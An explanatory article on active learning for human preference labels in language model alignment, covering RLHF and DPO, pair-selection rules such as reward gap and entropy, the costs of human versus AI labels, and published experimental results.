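# Active learning for human preference labels in language model alignment, and how it compares with AI labelling

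## Preference labels, oracles and the active learning loop

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This gives the model wide knowledge but leaves open how it should use that knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people share. A good assistant should recognise the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called alignment, to steer it towards the responses people want.

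Much of this stage relies on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. The prompt and its two responses form a *preference pair*, and the annotator's choice is the pair's *preference label*. Human labels are expensive, so researchers try to use fewer of them. Active learning reserves a limited number of labels for the pairs that should teach the model most. An alternative is to have another AI model label the pairs.

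Comparisons became the standard form of feedback partly because they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons also suffer less from bias and inconsistency than ratings on a scale. But a choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information. With so little information per label, a model can learn to reward an irrelevant feature that the preferred responses happened to share.

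### How labels train a model

The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three phases. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on good example responses to produce a starting model. They then collect preference labels on pairs of its responses and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the starting model so that its responses score higher.

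A label records only which response won, so training needs a rule that connects wins to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that response A beats response B equal to the sigmoid of the *reward gap*, the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 2 gives A a probability of 0.88, a gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 7 and 5 give the same result as scores of 1 and −1.

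The reward model is trained to produce scores that make the labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator preferred. Suppose the reward model scores response A 2 points higher than response B. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator also prefers A and 2.13 if the annotator prefers B, and in the second case the gradient with respect to the reward gap is about seven times as large. Labels that contradict a confident prediction change the reward model far more than labels that confirm it. This is one reason to expect a gain from choosing pairs carefully, although nobody can know which labels will contradict the model before collecting them.

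The reinforcement learning phase has a weakness to guard against, since the reward model is reliable only for text similar to the text in its training pairs. The objective therefore combines the reward with a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π<sub>θ</sub> the model under training and π<sub>ref</sub> the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward. The penalty also keeps the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

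RLHF is laborious, because developers have to train several models and sample from the language model throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), begins with a known solution to the objective above. For any reward function *r*, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

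where *Z(x)* is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Z(x)* is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very costly to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between them. The term cancels. Writing *y<sub>w</sub>* for the preferred response and *y<sub>l</sub>* for the other, the DPO loss is

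$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This has the same form as the reward model's loss, with β times the log ratio, called the *implicit reward*, in place of the score. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of response A by 12 and lowered that of response B by 8, their implicit rewards are 1.2 and −0.8. The gap is again 2, so the model in effect predicts that A wins with probability 0.88.

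Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with RLHF on controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found DPO at least as good. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO is also useful in active learning because the model being trained can score any pair without a reward model. These scores become informative only after some training. At first the model being trained is identical to the starting model, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted probability is 0.5 for every pair.

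### Choosing which items to label

Active learning is much older than language models. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, states its central hypothesis that a learning algorithm will perform better with less training data if it can choose that data. Active learning suits problems where unlabelled data is plentiful but labels are slow or costly to obtain. In speech recognition, for example, a trained linguist may need nearly seven hours to label the individual sounds in one minute of audio.

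In active learning, the *pool* is the stock of unlabelled items. The *oracle* is the person or model that labels items on request, and the learner treats its labels as correct. The *label budget* is the number of items, here preference pairs, that the oracle can label. An *acquisition function* scores unlabelled items to decide which ones go to the oracle. *Random selection* sends items to the oracle without scoring them and is the baseline that every acquisition function has to beat.

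Settles shows the possible gain with an artificial example. He drew 400 points from two overlapping clusters and trained a simple classifier to separate them. Its accuracy was 0.7 with 30 labels on randomly chosen points, and 0.9 with 30 labels on the points it classified with the least confidence, which lay close to its dividing line. The gain was smaller on real documents. The classifier's accuracy in sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey was 0.73 after 30 random labels and 0.81 after 30 selected ones.

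Both tasks have a single dividing line and a classifier that knows nothing at the start. A language model already has most of its abilities when preference training begins, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but cannot predict the size of the effect. Settles's test of success still applies. He plots performance against the number of labels and counts a method as better than random selection if its curve is higher at most or all points.

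### One round of active preference learning

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, adapted this cycle to DPO. One round of their procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample a large batch of prompts at random from the pool of prompts.
2. Have the current version of the model generate two responses to each prompt.
3. Score every resulting pair with the acquisition function.
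4. Send the highest-scoring pairs to the oracle and add the labelled pairs to the training set.
5. Train the model on the training set with the DPO loss, then begin the next round with the new version.

The loop stops when the label budget runs out. With a budget of 1,000 labels and 100 labels a round, it runs ten times. If each round starts from 400 prompts, the oracle labels a quarter of the pairs the model generates.

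In the training step, Muldrew and colleagues retrain from the starting model each time, using all the labels collected so far. This allows a clean comparison between acquisition functions, and it makes sense if a new batch of labels costs more than another training run. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating the current model instead. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) defines active preference learning broadly enough to cover both designs. Its definition fixes the order of the steps but leaves open the acquisition function, the number of responses per prompt and the training objective.

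### What changes when the model writes the responses

In classical active learning the pool is usually closed. The newsgroup posts exist before training begins, and choosing one has no effect on the rest. A preference learner, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, influences which data comes into existence as well as choosing which of it to label. Even if the prompts come from a fixed list, each round of training changes the responses the model writes, so choices made in the first round affect which response pairs the oracle can see in the fifth.

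Earlier researchers had tried having the learner generate its own items, with mixed results. Settles describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a handwriting recognition network generated images for people to label, but many of the images contained no recognisable character. Active preference learning runs less risk of this, since its pairs are based on real prompts and a fine-tuned language model writes readable text. However, it needs more computation. A classical learner can score an existing item immediately, whereas here the model has to write the responses before an acquisition function can compare them, and it then discards most of them.

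A researcher who studies newsgroup posts can hide the existing labels and reveal them on request. This does not work for responses the model has just written, because they have no labels yet, so the oracle has to be available during training. Muldrew and colleagues therefore used a language model in place of a human annotator, as many experiments in the field do.

The learner chooses a prompt, which determines the subject of the label, and a pair of responses for the oracle to compare. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, some of which may differ by little more than wording. Oh and colleagues first select the prompts for which the model is most uncertain about its response, then choose pairs from those prompts by their gap in implicit reward. A method that scores only prompts can use labels on near-identical responses, while one that scores only pairs has to generate responses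 to every prompt first.

Researchers must also decide when the model writes the responses. In the original form of DPO, developers sample responses from the starting model, collect all the labels and only then train. The dataset stays fixed, and other teams can reuse it without buying new labels. *On-policy* collection draws the responses from the current version of the model. The main argument for it, from Kaufmann and colleagues, is that the learner gains little from labels on text that the model would no longer produce. But annotators have to be ready whenever a round ends, and a pair that was on-policy in the second round may no longer be so in the eighth. Muldrew and colleagues keep such pairs in the training set anyway, so their data is on-policy when they collect it but less so when they train on it.

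Random selection in an on-policy loop also gets responses from the current model, so it shares any advantage that fresh data brings. Oh and colleagues therefore keep the prompt pool, starting model, method of generating responses and number of labels the same in both arms, and change only the rule for picking pairs. Comparing on-policy active learning with ordinary DPO on an old dataset would mix up the benefit of active selection with the benefit of fresh responses.

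### The textbook oracle and its replacements

Classical active learning usually assumes a single oracle that is always right and charges the same for every answer, which makes it much simpler than any real annotator. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) dropped these assumptions in *Proactive learning*, which allows for several oracles that may make mistakes, decline to answer or charge different prices. The learner must choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, and get the most out of a fixed budget. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* extends the idea to labels the learner already has, treating their correctness as uncertain and weighing the value of a correct label against the cost of obtaining it.

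Preference labels fit none of the textbook assumptions well. Annotators have different tastes, so two careful people can give opposite labels to the same pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the oracle picks the lower-scoring response 12% of the time when the reward gap is 2, and close to half the time when the gap is near zero. An acquisition function that favours pairs with similar scores will therefore collect many labels that are close to random. Labels also vary in cost, because two long technical answers take more effort to compare than two short greetings. A method that saves labels by picking the hardest pairs may therefore save proportionally less money than labels.

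A learner can combine labellers that differ in price and reliability. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* analyses this in theory for a cheap, weak labeller that is sometimes wrong and an oracle whose labels are treated as correct. The learner trains an additional classifier to predict where the two are likely to disagree, and queries the oracle only in those cases. The scheme needs fewer oracle labels if the weak labeller agrees with the oracle on a constant fraction of the examples near the decision boundary, where labels are most useful.

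Language models can now serve as the cheap labeller for preference pairs, and researchers disagree about how to use them. Some would keep human labels and select the pairs that people see. Others would replace human labels with *AI labels*, preference labels that a model produces in bulk. Xu and colleagues object to using either approach alone, because a model that trains on its own judgements can reinforce its errors, and a small human budget leaves most of the pool unused. They favour using AI labels for the pairs a model can judge reliably and human labels for the rest. This approach depends on telling the two kinds of pair apart before anyone has checked the answers.

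## What a human preference label costs and why

The savings from selecting or replacing human labels depend on what those labels cost, which varies widely. Paying a general annotator to compare two short summaries costs less than a dollar. Paying three doctors to each compare two long medical answers can cost $50 in reading time alone. Most of the difference comes from the length of the text, the annotators' expertise, the number of people who judge each pair and the share of labels that the buyer later throws away.

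### The price of one comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on human and on AI feedback, estimates that one human label cost $0.67 for a simple task. The annotator reads a Reddit post and two summaries, then picks the better summary. Google Cloud's annotation service charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words at the time, or about $0.11 per unit, and a post with its two summaries averaged 304 words.

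The same label from GPT-4 cost $0.06, about a twelfth as much as the human label. OpenAI then charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Each request contained 830 tokens of instructions and text, and the model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. The estimate covers two requests per label, with the summaries in opposite orders, because a model may favour a response for its position. The prices for the human and AI labels both date from 2023 and exclude annotator training, expert pay and the work of setting up the AI labeller.

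Most assistant responses are longer than a Reddit summary. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) presents an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 human-labelled pairs. The average pair has 2,638 characters of conversation followed by two responses of 1,695 characters each, or about 1,000 words in total. At Google's 2023 rate, one human label for such a pair would cost about $2.20. The cost of a GPT-4 label would rise only to about $0.11, because the instructions stay the same length. The human label would then cost about twenty times as much. Digital Divide Data, a labelling vendor, quotes a similar range for general comparisons, from well under a dollar to several dollars.

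Buyers can get more preference data from the reading they pay for by showing annotators more than two responses at once. Annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, according to OpenTrain's *How to scope an RLHF data program*. With texts as long as HelpSteer3's, ranking four responses takes about 1.6 times as much reading as comparing two, and it settles six comparisons. Some of the six follow from the others, since a response that beats B also beats anything B beats, so the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information. That is still almost three times as much per word read as a single comparison. The gain is limited because ranking becomes mentally demanding as the list grows, according to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026).

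### What annotators earn

Per-word prices apply to general annotators, while experts charge by the hour. Many experts find this work through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI laboratories. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business article from 2026, Mercor's experts earn $111 an hour on average, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal article from around the start of 2026, gives top rates of $45 for a video editor and $150 for a poet. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

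An annotator who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read a pair of average length in HelpSteer3. The table converts hourly pay into the cost of those four minutes.

| Annotator | Hourly pay | Four minutes of reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | $0.80–1.67 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $2.07 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | $4.00–10.00 | Dagens PS |
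| Average Mercor expert | $111 | $7.40 | Dagens PS |
| Doctor | $110–250 | $7.33–16.67 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $26.67 | PYMNTS |

These are not quoted prices for preference labels. Much expert work is writing difficult problems and correcting the model's answers, and a careful comparison takes longer than a single reading. The laboratory also pays the recruiter's margin. Mercor's gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, and the company reports paying out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. On those figures, clients pay roughly a third more than the experts receive.

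Rates for similar work also vary widely between platforms. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. Workers may also earn less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that offered Swedish-speaking data labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers described pay as low as €3.

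### Delay and stale responses

Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a laboratory buys preference data from a vendor. They first agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000. The early batches are partly for calibration, and buyers discard a larger share of them for poor quality. If a buyer discards a fifth of all the labels, each usable label costs 25% more than the contract price per label.

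Vendors' delivery schedules suit active learning poorly. With weekly deliveries, collecting the 1,000 labels in the earlier ten-round example would take ten weeks, although they would cost only $670 at the 2023 price for short summaries. Fewer, larger rounds would shorten the wait, but the model would be updated less often between choices of what to label. Buyers also cannot easily postpone a delivery, because vendors assign annotators weeks or months ahead.

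Labelling costs more when a model keeps changing, because its developers have to collect new labels. This is true even if the labelled responses only have to be *on-policy* in Lambert's sense, which is looser than that of reinforcement learning researchers and means that they come from the current family of models. According to Wolfe's *RLAIF*, Anthropic collected fresh data and retrained every week in its early RLHF work. Meta used more than a million human preference annotations for Llama 2, ten times the number of examples it used for ordinary fine-tuning. Lambert thinks laboratories probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model.

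Estimates of laboratories' total spending are rough and cover much more than preference labels. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's blog post, cites *Time* magazine's figure of about $1 billion a year for each major laboratory. The feature *Feeding the machine* reports estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies, which would be close to $2 billion each. But OpenAI itself forecast spending $500 million in one year to acquire training data, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

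Much of the spending on human data now goes to expert work other than preference labelling. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese feature on Mercor's workforce, describes contractors who write a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task takes several hours, and other workers then review it. Laboratories have spent billions of dollars on such criteria, so the growth in spending on human data does not show that preference labels have become more expensive or that laboratories buy more of them.

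### Quality control and repeated votes

The HelpSteer3 dataset shows how much work can go into one reliable label. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions worked on it. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. They chose among six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and wrote one or two sentences to justify the choice.

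Three to five people judged each pair independently, so at $2.20 a judgement, each pair would cost $6.60 to $11. Wang and colleagues do not publish what NVIDIA paid, but at that rate the whole dataset would have cost about $270,000 to $450,000, not counting expert pay.

The developers then discarded some of the annotations they had paid for. They dropped any pair that an annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and excluded the pair if these differed by more than two points. They averaged the three judgements and left out ties, the pairs that averaged zero, when they trained reward models. The 40,476 pairs in the release include these ties, so fewer are useful for training.

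Written justifications also take time, and they add little to the label itself. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, which has not yet passed peer review, reports that in HelpSteer3 the choice between two responses carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference. Scores and written comments added only modestly. The comments helped explain why annotators disagreed, so a buyer who drops them saves money on each label but loses a way to find bad instructions.

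Buyers can also press for more labels per hour. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. This lowers the price per label, but rushed annotators may skip the checking that makes a label reliable.

### How disagreement raises the price of information

Published measures of agreement are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the pairs with the most disagreement, so it overstates how much the original annotators agreed.

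In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, three people ranked the outputs of several trained models on about 2,000 items. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, ranged from 0.6 to 0.7. Three unrelated rankings would give about 0.33, so this range corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.4 to 0.55 between two people's rankings. OpenTrain cites RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, as showing that people reach only 60–70% accuracy on some preference test sets.

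Information theory shows what such error rates cost. Suppose that one response really is better and that, before the label arrives, each response is equally likely to be the better one. A label that is always right then supplies one bit. A label that is right with probability *p* supplies

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The formula gives 0.19 bits for a label that is right 75% of the time, less than a fifth of what a perfect label would supply. The table applies the formula to a label that costs $0.67. It also shows how often two annotators of that accuracy would agree if their errors were independent.

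| Accuracy of one label | Two annotators agree | Bits per label | Cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 0.53 | $1.26 |
| 75% | 63% | 0.19 | $3.55 |
| 65% | 55% | 0.07 | $10.16 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.03 | $23.06 |

Buyers usually respond to unreliable labels by collecting several votes on the same pair. If three people are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time and carries 0.37 bits. That is twice the information of a single label for three times the price, so each label yields about 0.125 bits. Some of the loss comes from recording only the winner, because a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a split one. A buyer who keeps the vote counts gets 0.45 bits, which is still less than the 0.57 bits from labelling three different pairs once each.

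On this calculation, a developer with plenty of unlabelled pairs should spread votes across more pairs rather than collect several on each. Repeated votes still help to identify careless annotators and to build test sets, where researchers need to trust each answer. They also protect training from the most damaging wrong labels, those that contradict a confident prediction.

The calculation assumes that annotators make independent errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) offers the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". Errors of this kind tend to cancel out over many labels. But if all three annotators prefer the longer answer out of habit, the majority label will repeat their mistake, and the money spent on extra votes will be wasted. When annotators differ in taste, a majority label records the most common taste but doesn't show how many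 people disagree.

### Why hard pairs cost more

A label carries the most information when the pair is balanced, meaning that the learner considers either response equally likely to be better. If the learner gives response A an 88% chance of being better, a label that is right 75% of the time carries only 0.08 bits, less than half of what it would carry on a balanced pair. But many balanced pairs contain two responses of about equal quality, so annotators read more slowly, look up more claims and disagree more often. If the subject is technical, only an expert can make the comparison. Each of these effects raises the price per bit of information, and together they multiply.

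Suppose a general annotator labels an easy pair of short summaries for $0.67 and is right 90% of the time, which works out to $1.26 per bit of information. If a specialist earning $111 an hour spends four minutes on a long, close pair and is right 65% of the time, the label costs $7.40 and provides 0.07 bits of information. That is about $112 per bit, nearly 90 times as much. The accuracies are illustrative, since published prices vary by length and field but not by the difficulty of individual pairs.

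Quality control makes the problem worse. Close pairs are more likely to end in a tie or wide disagreement. HelpSteer3's rules would exclude both from reward model training, so the buyer would pay three to five people without getting a usable label.

The 2025 version of Lambert's book describes pipelines in which people label the challenging items and a model labels most of the rest. The $0.67 estimate comes from ordinary pairs, so a laboratory that sends people only the hard ones should expect to pay more per label.

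However, a pair that is hard for the model may be easy for a person. A model may fail to identify which of two drug doses is correct, while a pharmacist recognises it at once. The pharmacist's time is expensive, but the label takes little of it and is very likely to be right. The price of a label rises with the pair's difficulty for the model when the two responses are similar in quality, but rises much less when the model lacks information that the annotator has. A selection method that could distinguish these cases would save money as well as reduce the number of labels needed.

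### When money cannot buy more labels

A laboratory with enough money for labels can still run short of qualified annotators. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply, even though its network includes more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers. Foody sells this work, so he benefits if it seems scarce, but Lambert describes the same shortage from the buyer's side. Laboratories have to book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and vendors tend to serve large or famous customers first.

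The shortage arises partly because people are hard to find and vet. According to Bianet, Mercor says it accepts only 1–2% of applicants, and people with doctorates complain online that they cannot get a contract. Better screening could bring some of them in without raising pay, but it would help less in fields where few people can judge the work.

As models improve, fewer people can tell which of two advanced answers is better, and higher pay cannot quickly produce more of them. This may be happening in mathematics. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI. He writes problems that he expects no model to solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT answers them in half an hour.

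In fields that need expert labellers, the experts' time limits the number of labels more than money does. A specialist who works 20 hours a week can judge 300 pairs at four minutes each, but only 100 at twelve minutes each. If randomly selected pairs take four minutes and an acquisition function picks pairs that take twelve, each of its labels must be three times as useful to match random selection.

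## The case for selecting pairs: scores computed from the model being trained

Supporters of active selection argue that labels differ enough in value to make choosing them worthwhile. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts. A model answers "Are you an AI assistant?" in much the same way every time, so a label on two of its answers teaches it almost nothing. When asked how to hack a computer, the model may comply or refuse, and a label can teach it which to do. On this view, a developer who can afford only 1,000 labels should not use any of them on near-identical answers.

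The developer has to identify the useful pairs before paying for any labels. The easiest evidence to obtain is the response probabilities and implicit rewards of the model being trained.

### Scoring prompts by entropy and pairs by reward gap

Muldrew and colleagues tested two such scores. The first, response entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible responses to a prompt:

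$$H(x) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

A prompt that always gets the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one with 1,000 equally likely answers has an entropy of 6.9. The exact value depends on every possible response, so Muldrew and colleagues estimate it from eight samples.

A model may have high entropy on a prompt and still predict which responses people would prefer. For example, a request for a poem has high entropy because the model could write many different poems, even if it ranks them well. Entropy also grows with length, because the log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token response contributes 14 to the average and a 40-token response contributes 28. Selecting for entropy therefore tends to pick prompts with long answers, which take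 annotators longer to read.

The second score is the size of the implicit reward gap between two responses. Muldrew and colleagues send the pairs with the *largest* gaps to the oracle, so they ask about the comparisons whose winner the model predicts most confidently. This is the reverse of Settles's example, in which the classifier learned most from the points it was least sure about. Their reason comes from the gradient of the DPO loss, which for one labelled pair is

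$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)$$

The weight *w* is the probability the model gave to the losing response. With a gap of 4, *w* is 0.02 if the label matches the model's prediction and 0.98 if it doesn't. Muldrew and colleagues expect a model to make many mistakes early in training, so they look for confident predictions, hoping some will be wrong.

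They also combined the two scores, because they hypothesised that the model's predictions are more often wrong on high-entropy prompts. In their summarisation experiment, each round of this hybrid starts with 8,192 prompts and keeps the 2,048 with the highest entropy. The model writes a pair of responses to each, and the oracle labels the 128 pairs with the largest gaps. The model generates almost 70,000 responses a round to estimate entropy and form the pairs, compared with 256 for random selection.

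### Results on film reviews and summaries

The experiment used two small models. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters learned to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 stood in for the human labellers and also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. Muldrew and colleagues chose it over the cheaper GPT-3.5 after asking each model to label 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its answer more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 only about 60%.

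The table gives average win rates over nine random seeds, against the starting model's continuations for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Reward gap | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
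| Summaries | 128 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The reward gap could not help with the first 128 labels, because every implicit reward is zero before training. With 256 labels on reviews, it beat random selection by 6 percentage points, far more than the standard errors of less than 1 point. The hybrid reached 0.89 with 512 labels, while random selection reached 0.88 with 768, so the hybrid needed about a third fewer labels. The evidence from summaries is weaker, because the lead of 4 points at 512 labels is a little under three times its standard error.

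Selecting pairs by entropy alone brought no consistent gain. Adding entropy to the reward gap helped on only one of the two tasks, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone. They also tested a version that takes one training step on each new batch instead of retraining from the start. In this version, the reward gap again beat random selection on reviews, though with only three seeds.

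To check their explanation, they compared the model's predictions with GPT-4's labels. Large-gap batches contained many confident errors, whereas predictions in random batches were spread fairly evenly across confidence levels. But a rule that selects confident predictions will also select many correct ones, which barely change the model.

### Close calls or clear gaps

A standard result in statistics points towards the opposite rule. The Fisher information of a label measures how much it helps to estimate an unknown quantity. For the reward gap in a Bradley-Terry model, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first response wins. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Estimating a gap near 4 therefore takes about 14 times as many labels as estimating a gap near 0 with the same precision. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025)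 compares a large gap to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's strength.

Muldrew and colleagues could reply that *p* here is the true probability, while the learner has only an estimate that may be badly wrong. A short calculation tests this reply. Suppose the model gives its predicted winner a probability of *p*, and the oracle agrees with a frequency of *a*. The gradient weight is 1 − *p* when the oracle agrees and *p* when it disagrees, so its mean is

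$$\bar w = a(1-p) + (1-a)p = 0.5 - 2(p - 0.5)(a - 0.5)$$

A close call always has a weight of 0.5. A confident prediction has a higher mean weight only if *a* is below 0.5, meaning that the model is wrong more often than right on such pairs. If the model is calibrated (*a* = *p*), the mean weight is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which ranks pairs in the same order as the Fisher information.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, measured this accuracy on a larger model. The model predicted the winner correctly for 61–63% of pairs selected for large gaps and 54–55% of pairs selected for small gaps. Even if the model had been completely certain about every large-gap pair, an accuracy of 63% would give a mean weight of only 0.37.

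The mean leaves out the spread of the weights, however. Close calls all have weights near 0.5, while large gaps give some weights near 0 and others near 1. If the gradients of different pairs point in unrelated directions, the length of the combined update depends on the mean *squared* weight, which gives more influence to the few large corrections:

$$\overline{w^2} = a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2$$

This exceeds the close-call value of 0.25 whenever *a* is below (*p* + 0.5)/2, halfway between chance and the model's confidence. At a gap of 4, an accuracy below 74% is enough. Muldrew's rule can therefore produce larger updates just because the model is overconfident. The table shows the size of this effect for a model that is right 60% of the time.

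| Reward gap | Stated confidence | Fisher information | Mean weight if calibrated | Mean weight if right 60% | Mean squared weight if right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

A larger update is not always more useful, because part of it only makes the model less confident. This improves the model's probabilities but doesn't necessarily change which response it ranks higher.

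### How the answer changes during training

Yang and colleagues compared the rules directly and found that small gaps worked best. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with DPO on 10,000 examples. The model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model PairRM served as the simulated oracle. Small-gap pairs did better than random pairs and large-gap pairs did worse, both when choosing among the 28 possible pairs for a prompt and when choosing across the whole collection. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps even beat training on all 20,000.

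Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, small-gap selection kept improving the model, while random selection brought gains for only one or two rounds before the win rate fell. Yang and colleagues also compared using more prompts in early rounds with using more in late rounds. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate against GPT-4's responses was 13.5% for more prompts early and 12.1% for more prompts late. The difference almost disappeared when PairRM was the judge.

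Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict with Muldrew's result to the models' starting points. Muldrew's models had no preference training and very few labels, so their confident predictions were less reliable. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) adds some support. In its tests, Muldrew's method did well on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model but fell below random selection on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It fell behind in later rounds, when a large gap more often meant that the model was confident and right. The method's good first round on Llama 2 more likely came from entropy or chance than from the confident errors Lin and colleagues credit, because every gap is zero before training.

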